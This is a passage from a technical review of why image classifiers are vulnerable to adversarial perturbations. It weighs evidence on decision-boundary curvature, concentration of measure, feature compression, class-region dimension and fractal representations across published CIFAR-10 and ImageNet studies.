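Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between 1/4 and 1/100 of the input dimensions. The average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. They infer that the boundaries curve little near images, and drawings of two-dimensional slices support this except where boundaries between different pairs of classes meet. If the boundaries folded toward the images in most directions, the perturbations would have been much shorter than predicted.

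The result predicts the ratio between two distances, and that ratio is the same whether r is 0.01 or 10. The result therefore does not link flatness to a long adversarial distance.

Curvature may matter more for universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that treating the boundary as flat does not fully explain them, and that curvature is an important part of what this leaves out. Paiton and colleagues also report a positive correlation between curvature and vulnerability, but neither result concerns fractal dimension.

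### Concentration of measure

In a high-dimensional cube, any region that fills half the volume has almost all the rest of the volume close to it. This is an example of concentration of measure, and it can make inputs vulnerable without any folding. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) turns it into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, and that the density of the class is nowhere more than U times that of evenly spread points. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or within l2 distance ε of the boundary with probability at least

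1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For evenly spread inputs, U = 1, and the probability is at least 99.3% at ε = 1. The formula does not depend on n or on the shape of the boundary. A distance of 1 is small in the CIFAR-10 cube, whose diagonal is 55.4.

The main objection is that images are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the assumption of even spread on photographs of vegetable seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. For each class, they computed the volume of a box that contained all its images, with sides along the main directions in which they varied. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller box. To have enough images, they added flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies.

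For seed images of 32 × 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80, so a class in a box of that size must have a U of at least e^(0.80 × 3,072), or about 10^1,067. The formula then gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. At 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ was 2.91, which makes the bound even weaker.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. This concentration is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Even then, training may not find a good boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a classifier can label the whole surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it, in any of the many directions away from the surface.

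Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked 192 trained networks at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per color value needed to fool it on 90% of images. As resolution increased, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. They conclude that more input dimensions make attacks easier, but leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

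That conclusion depends on measuring the change per color value. The number of color values rose 39-fold, so the total l2 length of the perturbation increased, from 1.97 to 5.22 for food pictures and from 0.93 to 1.22 for AI-generated pictures. The attacks became less visible, but the boundary did not get closer in l2 distance.

Earlier studies also suggest that concentration is not enough to explain the vulnerability of trained networks. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from real data and concluded that it is not the only cause. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the best robust training methods fall far short of the limit that concentration implies. It adds that the usual calculation does not use the labels, so the limit may be unrealistic.

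### Small margins that random noise does not reveal

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain how a boundary can be close to most inputs without showing up in tests with random noise. Suppose an input is at distance r from a flat boundary, and we add a perturbation drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance that it crosses is at most

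½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072, this is one in ten million when δ = 10r and about 3 in 10^28 when δ = 5r. The same work extends the result to boundaries that wiggle moderately around a flat surface.

Sutton and colleagues tested this with networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair of classes, an attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, each up to five times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.6% of the images changed label under at least one perturbation. When the perturbations were up to ten times as long as the attack, 41% did.

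These percentages are low enough to show that random testing is unreliable, but they are far higher than expected for a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, at least one of 2,000 attempts at ten times the adversarial distance should succeed for at most 0.02% of images. The boundaries may bend toward the images, or the attack may have overestimated the distance. If the true distance were two-thirds of the measured one, the formula's upper limit would be about one success in 2,000 attempts.

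This explanation shows why noise fails to reveal a nearby boundary, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show why training puts the boundary there. Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception, in which the data extend right up to a flat boundary. Typical distances can then shrink as n grows, in which case random noise changes a steady share of labels in any number of dimensions.

### Feature compression

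Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that a network is fragile because it uses only a small part of the difference between classes. They compare such a network with a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest training point. Their simplest example has d training points in d dimensions, each in its own class, with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. The points are about √(2d) apart, so the nearest-point classifier tolerates perturbations up to about half that distance, √(d/2), which is 39 when d = 3,072.

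Suppose a linear network gives each training point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others. The weights for a class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves one direction. The class's own point typically has a coordinate of about 1 in that direction, although it lies about √d from the origin. Moving the point by about 1 reduces its score to 0, and a similar move in a second direction raises another class's score to 1. The combined length of these moves does not grow with d, so the network's robustness is only about 1/√d of the nearest-point classifier's.

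Both classifiers' boundaries are made of flat pieces and have the same dimension. The difference comes from the angle of those pieces, as in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting. Gao and colleagues note that earlier explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability both to boundaries that are too smooth and to boundaries that curve too much. In their example, the vulnerability arises without curvature or roughness.

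The main objection is that most of the theorems cover linear networks and artificial Gaussian data. Gao and colleagues leave more general data, networks and training methods to future work. Their ImageNet test used only four pictures of English springers, which they perturbed until a network labeled them as Afghan hounds. From the lengths they report, each perturbation was between 5.9% and 7.2% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture. That is a large loss of robustness, but a much smaller one than a reduction to 1/√d, which would be about 0.2% for color images of 299 × 299 pixels. A nearest-point rule also classifies photographs poorly, so a classifier may not be able to match its robustness and still be highly accurate.

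### Closer is not the same as easier to find

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary and a standard loss, this gradient points along the shortest path across the boundary. The gradient can be nearly perpendicular to the shortest path if the boundary is folded.

Suppose the sine-curve classifier scores an input by its height above the curve, y − 0.1 sin(2πx/0.001). Moving vertically changes this score at a rate of 1, but moving horizontally can change it at a rate of up to 628. An input at height 0.3 is only 0.2 from the boundary, but at more than 99.9% of horizontal positions, a single gradient step of length 0.25 moves it less than 0.2 toward the axis and fails to cross. A flat boundary on the axis would be farther away, at 0.3, but a gradient step of length 0.3 would always reach it.

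Folds can therefore bring a boundary closer while making the classifier look more robust. An attack that does not use gradients, such as a search along the line to an image with another label, can expose the error. Cubuk and colleagues cite evidence that some defenses against small perturbations only hide useful gradients and fail against such attacks. Burfitt and colleagues found that vanishing gradients can make smooth boundaries hard to find too. If researchers compare roughness with attack success alone, differences in how well the attack finds the boundary could hide a real relationship or create a false one.

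### When roughness does expose more inputs

Roughness implies greater exposure if two classifiers have the same share of inputs within some distance ε₀, and their exponents stay constant from ε₀ down to ε. A boundary with exponent α then has

(ε₀/ε)^(1−α)

times as many inputs within ε as a smooth one. These must be true distances for the inputs of interest, measured in the same norm.

A boundary whose apparent dimension is 0.1 above n − 1 between distances of 0.25 and 0.004 would have 1.5 times as many inputs within 0.004 as a smooth boundary with the same share of inputs within 0.25. With the Koch curve's excess of 0.26, it would have 2.9 times as many. The extra inputs would be open to smaller perturbations, but an attacker who could use the full 0.25 would fool the same share with either boundary. Folding increases that share only if it brings the boundary within 0.25 of inputs that were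 farther away, which depends on the height and position of the folds as well as their dimension.

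## What measurements on trained networks show about boundary shape and robustness

No published study appears to have measured both the box-counting dimension of a decision boundary and adversarial distances on the same trained networks. Alexiev's dimension score and the measurements of boundary volume concern accuracy on new images, not robustness. Zhang and colleagues showed that errors under attack depend on how many inputs lie near the boundary, but they leave open whether this helps explain why neural networks are so sensitive to changes in certain directions.

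The available studies measure the curvature of the boundary or of the loss, the number of flat pieces, the spread of class regions, and the smoothness of a network's internal representation of images, but not the boundary's box-counting dimension. The networks in these studies all have boundaries of true dimension n − 1, so true dimension cannot explain why some networks are more robust than others.

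### Distances in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance and curvature of the decision boundary around CIFAR-10 images. They mainly compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, one with ordinary training and the other trained on adversarial perturbations of size 0.5. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which both networks classified correctly.

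For each image, an optimizer looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. It then repeatedly looked for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to 50 directions. The published accuracies imply that the following numbers of images out of 100 change label within distance ε.

| Distance ε | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
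|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, the boundary is within 0.25 of most images even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moves it several times farther away.

The counts for the first direction are a small-sample version of the near-boundary share f(ε). For the adversarially trained network, this share rises from 5% at ε = 0.1 to 60% at ε = 1. That is a log-log slope of 1.08, with a standard error of about 0.19 because there are only 100 images. If inputs were evenly spread, a smooth boundary would give a slope of 1, and one as rough as a Koch curve would give 0.74. The result fits a smooth boundary but is too imprecise to rule out some roughness. It is also not a proper estimate of dimension, because real images are not evenly spread.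 For the ordinary network, the share is already 98% at ε = 0.25, which leaves too short a range to fit a slope.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each subspace that the attack directions span. The distance grew gradually as they added dimensions, with little variation between the attack directions. If thin spikes of another class reached toward the image, the distance would jump as soon as a direction missed them. Paiton and colleagues therefore reject an earlier hypothesis that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples.

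This is good evidence against spikes as the usual cause, but it does not exclude fine folds, because a hundred directions sample a 50-dimensional subspace very thinly. Paiton and colleagues also left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which could remove up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the other.

The pattern was similar in the larger network WideResNet-70-16 and in networks trained on handwritten digits. Distances depended much more on the training method than on the architecture.

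### Curvature near images

A surface can bend differently in different directions. A smooth boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. A cylinder of radius 2 has a principal curvature of 1/2 around its circumference and 0 along its length. A boundary between two classes of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

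Paiton and colleagues calculated the curvatures of decision boundaries from the first and second derivatives of the difference between two class scores. This doesn't work for ReLU networks, whose boundaries have zero curvature on each flat piece and no defined curvature where the pieces meet, so they trained networks with ELU units, which replace ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve. They used 50 test images and ten attack directions for each.

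Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near images. In both networks, the boundary curved more within subspaces spanned by attack directions than within random subspaces. The difference between the two training methods was also clearer in the attack subspaces, so a study that used only random subspaces could miss much of it.

With ordinary training, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image on either side of the measured point. Measuring at the boundary point nearest the image may explain part of this. If that point is at distance r, the boundary cannot enter the ball of radius r around the image. At that point, the boundary cannot bend toward the image more sharply than the ball's surface does, but there is no limit on how sharply it can bend away. On a wavy boundary, for example, the nearest point is usually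 a crest, where the boundary bends away from the image.

Curvature and vulnerability are correlated, but comparing two training methods cannot show that curvature causes vulnerability. Adversarial training directly trains a network to keep the boundary away from images, and the flattening could be a side effect. A third change, such as a shift in which image features the network uses, could also cause both the flattening and the boundary's greater distance from images. The WideResNet curvature results also come from only ten images, with eight attack directions each.

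### Disagreements over the curvature formula

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for boundary curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave an average error of about 150. The printed formula omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1.

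A formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016 includes this step, and its average error was only 0.1. The formula returns ten numbers for a sphere with nine curvatures. Nine correct values and an extra zero would produce exactly this average error, and the same explanation fits the errors for the other spheres. Apart from the extra zero, the formula's values therefore appear to be correct.

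Paiton and colleagues' published derivation has a wrong index in one of the mixed second derivatives. Their sphere test can't detect the mistake because the mixed derivatives of a sphere's equation are zero. The mistake may not have affected their measurements, because they suggest rotating the axes before the calculation, and the faulty term disappears if the rotation points one axis along the gradient.

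### Curved directions that many images share

Earlier work on curvature concerned universal perturbations, each of which makes a classifier mislabel most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) attributes them to directions in which the boundary curves around many images.

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from an image and the boundary curves around the image in a circle of radius 50. If the image moves perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, it meets the boundary after a distance of √(50² − 49²), or about 10. It would never meet a flat boundary this way. If the same perpendicular direction works for most images, one perturbation of that length can fool the network on most of them.

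The theorem assumes that all adversarial distances equal 1 and that the boundary has curvature of at least κ around most images, in most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of about

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ,

apart from a factor in the first term that depends on how many images it must fool. For κ = 0.02 and m = 100, this is about 12. Random noise typically needs a length of about 55 to cross a flat boundary at distance 1 from a CIFAR-10 image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such shared directions in trained networks.

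Curvature therefore makes it easier for one perturbation to work on many images. It does not explain why the boundary is close to each image, because the theorem takes that distance as given.

### Training with a curvature penalty

The closest experiment to a causal test is in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers first gave ordinary networks some extra training on adversarial examples. Afterward, the decision boundaries looked flatter in plotted slices, and the curvature of the loss around 100 test images had fallen sharply. They then penalized curvature directly to test whether lowering it would improve robustness without training on adversarial examples.

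Their argument treats the loss near an image as a quadratic function. Let c be the increase in loss needed to change the label, g the length of the loss gradient and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The adversarial distance is then at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

If g = c = 1, the formula gives 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. It is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

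In the formula, curvature reduces the distance only when c and g stay the same. A loss with no curvature but a steep gradient can put the boundary close to an image, as in the average-brightness classifier.

The penalty compares the gradient of the loss ℓ at an image x with the gradient a short step away:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h².

Here z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly, and h sets the step length. A finite step also detects bending in ReLU networks, whose scores have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. It measures bending at the scale of an attack instead of at infinitely small scales.

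Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each color value by up to 8/255.

| Network and test | Accuracy after ordinary training | With curvature penalty | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
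| WideResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

They describe the result as on par with adversarial training, although robust accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower with the penalty. The increase from zero is still large, which makes a pure side effect unlikely, so something the penalty changes must improve robustness.

It is less clear that this is the shape of the boundary, because the penalty acts on the loss. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 changes the loss and its curvature but leaves every label, and therefore the boundary, the same. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that different losses can also produce different scores with the same boundary. For two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell-shaped distributions, the best possible scores under cross-entropy, the usual training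 loss, and under squared error are zero on the same flat surface. The cross-entropy score rises at a constant rate across that surface, while the squared-error score rises fastest there and levels off on either side.

The penalty may also change the gradient or move the boundary without flattening it. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to change the boundary's curvature while keeping the gradient and the loss at each image fixed.

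Low curvature also makes attacks easier to carry out. In a test with perturbations of up to 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After the extra training on adversarial examples, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%. Measured with the one-step attack alone, the improvement would have been 23 percentage points instead of 57. The robust accuracies from the penalty experiment are likewise upper limits, which a stronger attack might lower.

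### Later evidence on curvature

Later studies using related but different methods support a connection between curvature and robustness. In ImageNet experiments, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far networks depart from linear behavior under small random perturbations. The average error of the linear approximation was 0.00355 for an ordinary network and 0.0000082 for an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 0% for the ordinary network and 56.2% for the adversarially trained one.

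A third network, trained with a penalty on gradient size, also became about a hundred times more linear than the ordinary one. Penalizing one property of the loss can therefore change another, so it is harder to attribute the gains in the earlier experiment to curvature alone.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) varied the curvature of activation functions and found that low curvature largely prevented robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses upper limits on a network's curvature to guarantee a minimum adversarial distance.

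### Evidence that robust boundaries need more pieces

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that robust networks have more complicated boundaries, but they measure complexity by the number of flat pieces.

The argument holds even in two dimensions. Suppose class A has a point at (0, 0.5) and class B has points at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The horizontal line y = 0.25 separates the classes but is only 0.25 from each point. A classifier that resists perturbations of length 1 must assign (0, 0) to class A, because it is 0.5 from the class A point. But (0, 0) is midway between the class B points, so no straight line can separate it from both of them, and the boundary needs at least two straight pieces. If each piece lies on the perpendicular bisector between the class A point and one of the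 class B points, every point is 1.03 from the boundary, about four times as far as with the horizontal line.

Kienitz and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in real images. For each training image, they took the 3,072 nearest images from another class and found the weighted average of them that was closest to the original. No flat surface can put this average on one side and all the images that make it up on the other. If the average is close enough to the original image that a robust network should give both the same label, they call it a critical point.

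In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 2.751 apart, so perturbing each by less than half that distance, 1.375, can never make them identical. Kienitz and colleagues found 132 critical points within 1.375 of the original image, the closest at a distance of 0.578.

Kienitz and colleagues then tested 13 published robust networks at these points and, for comparison, retrained each architecture from scratch on the ordinary training images. In one pair, the share of critical points with the same label as the original image was 0.52 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for the robust one. In three other pairs, the shares were 0.50 and 0.94, 0.54 and 0.92, and 0.62 and 0.79. They infer that the robust networks have more flat pieces.

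This inference depends on the network correctly labeling the images that make up each average, because otherwise a single flat piece may be enough. This condition matters because robust networks often make more mistakes on ordinary images. The test also covers only 132 places, and an ordinary network could have extra pieces elsewhere. A robust network changes its label less often within a short distance of any image, so the higher shares are partly another measure of its robustness.

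It is also unclear whether critical points should keep the labels of their original images, since most are blurred pictures with no recognizable object. Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of critical points to the training data, including some farther from their original images. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell when these points had the original image's label but rose when they had the other class's label. There were no critical points for handwritten digits, so the method cannot show whether robustness requires extra pieces there.

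The conclusion agrees with the experiment in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, where the nearest-neighbor classifier was more robust than the neural networks and had a more complicated boundary. But that comparison was between different kinds of classifier.

Exact counts of the boundary's flat pieces show the opposite trend. On two interlocking spirals, Piwek and colleagues found fewer pieces after adversarial training, but accuracy also improved, so a better fit could have explained the drop. In a second experiment on a three-by-three grid of clusters, all the networks had 100% accuracy. Adversarial training still lowered the average from 43 pieces to 36 over ten runs of each method, a difference of about three standard errors.

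The networks Piwek and colleagues studied had only two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each. They measured robustness with random noise instead of attacks, and adversarial training raised accuracy under noise only slightly, from 96.4% to 97.2%. Their result shows that a more robust boundary can have fewer pieces, but it doesn't establish this for networks that classify photographs.

### How a boundary can be flatter and have more bends

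One boundary can be flatter than another near images yet have more bends overall. Suppose the first boundary has a single, slightly rounded bend at the point nearest to an image, and the second has ten such bends, all far from any image. The first has two nearly flat pieces and the second has eleven, but measuring curvature at the point nearest to the image would show a bend only in the first.

The critical points described by Kienitz and colleagues suggest why robust training might produce such a boundary. If an image lies between images of another class, the boundary must bend around it to stay far from it. The bends can be at the corners of the surrounding region, while the part of the boundary nearest the image is the middle of a flat side.

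Each boundary between two classes can be flat, but the full boundary has an edge wherever three classes meet. Paiton and colleagues found two patterns that would fit this picture. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near images than between them. It also increased the variety of other labels near images in eight of the ten classes for ResNet-50, but in only six for WideResNet. Their curvature measurements cover one pair of classes at a time, so they leave out the edges where three classes meet.

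*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that late in training, a network's output becomes almost constant around the training points, and the bends in its output gather near the decision boundary. Having fewer linear regions around the data is associated with greater robustness. The number of regions near the data can therefore fall while the decision boundary still has many bends.

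The results of Paiton and Kienitz can both be true under this explanation, but no experiment has confirmed it. Confirming it would require measuring curvature near images and counting flat pieces farther away in the same networks.

### The measured dimension of class regions

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) linked robustness to a different kind of dimension, that of the region of inputs to which a network gives a particular label with a probability above 0.9. The study compared 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers.

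To sample a region, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until the class probability exceeded 0.9. They then calculated the participation ratio of the samples. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main perpendicular directions in which the samples vary, this ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in ten directions and none in the others gives 10. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

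| CIFAR-10 samples | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Class regions of an ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Class regions of the most robust networks | about 70% | about 250 |
| Real images of one class | | about 10 |

Across the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy generally had lower participation ratios. The same trend appeared on ImageNet. A second estimate, based on distances between neighboring samples, also fell as robustness rose. Salvatore and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

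Their explanation is that a region with more dimensions fills more of the input space and so comes closer to every image. They illustrate it with a randomly placed ellipsoid that extends in only d of the n input dimensions. Each of the n − d missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid. With n = 3,072, the missing dimensions add about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid but only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

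The class regions of a real network have the full dimension of the input space, 3,072. If a network gives an input a probability above 0.9 for some class, it does the same for all sufficiently similar inputs, so the region contains a small solid ball. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread in different directions, and does not measure the dimension of the region or its boundary. In the average-brightness classifier, each class fills half of the cube and has a participation ratio of almost 3,072, but the boundary is flat and has dimension 3,071.

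The sampling method weakens the result further. If a network is easy to fool, a few small steps turn random noise into a confident example of any class, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which spreads nearly equally in all 3,072 directions. A more robust network requires larger changes, which move the samples away from pure noise and can lower the ratio. The ratio therefore partly measures how far the procedure had to move the noise, which is itself a kind of robustness.

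Salvatore and colleagues present this distance as a second test of their explanation. The average squared distance from the starting noise was about 600 for the regions with the lowest ratios and close to zero for those with the highest. Because the ratio and the distance come from the same procedure, their agreement supports the explanation less than agreement between two independent measurements would.

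The most robust networks provide some evidence that the regions themselves changed. A few samples from their classes with the lowest participation ratios look like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from the ordinary network look like noise. But none of the experiments changed the participation ratio directly to test whether robustness would change as a result.

### A test of fractal representations

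Another hypothesis concerns fractal structure inside the network. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, who studied the visual cortex of mice, derived a condition for a population of neurons to represent images smoothly. Rank the directions in which the neurons' activity varies from the largest variance to the smallest. If the variance in the k-th direction falls as k^(−α), a smooth representation of d-dimensional images requires α to be above

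1 + 2/d.

If the variance falls more slowly than a threshold rate, fine details contribute so much that almost identical images can have very different representations. For images with thousands of dimensions, this threshold is very close to 1. Such a fractal representation has been suggested as a possible reason why artificial networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

In *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur tested whether fractal representations explain adversarial vulnerability. They showed 3,000 images to each of eleven ImageNet networks and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer. In all eleven, the variance fell fast enough for the representation to count as smooth. Networks of these kinds are known to be vulnerable, so they reject the fractal explanation.

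The test shows that a network can be vulnerable without this sign of a fractal representation. However, the fits covered at most the 10th through 316th directions, so they give an apparent exponent over about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect any network of this type to meet the condition in theory, because its output is piecewise differentiable.

The exponent does not measure the decision boundary either. The final layer divides the representation with flat surfaces, and the variances do not show where these surfaces lie or how close an image is to them. The variances also describe how the representation differs between photographs, which may not show how it changes under an attack.

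In a second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the exponent through training. They added penalties on correlations between units and on the network's sensitivity to its input, then trained CIFAR-10 networks to 92% accuracy. The correlation penalty pushed some networks below the smoothness threshold. Under attack, some of these networks were more accurate than those above the threshold and others less. The most robust network had a small correlation penalty and no sensitivity penalty.

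This experiment is better evidence than the survey of existing networks because it changed the exponent deliberately, and it showed no sign that a fractal representation makes a network easier to fool. The results for the sensitivity penalty are less reliable because, to save computation, Schaeffer and colleagues penalized sums of the network's derivatives instead of the individual derivatives. Large positive and negative derivatives can cancel in a sum, so a network could have a low penalty and still be highly sensitive.
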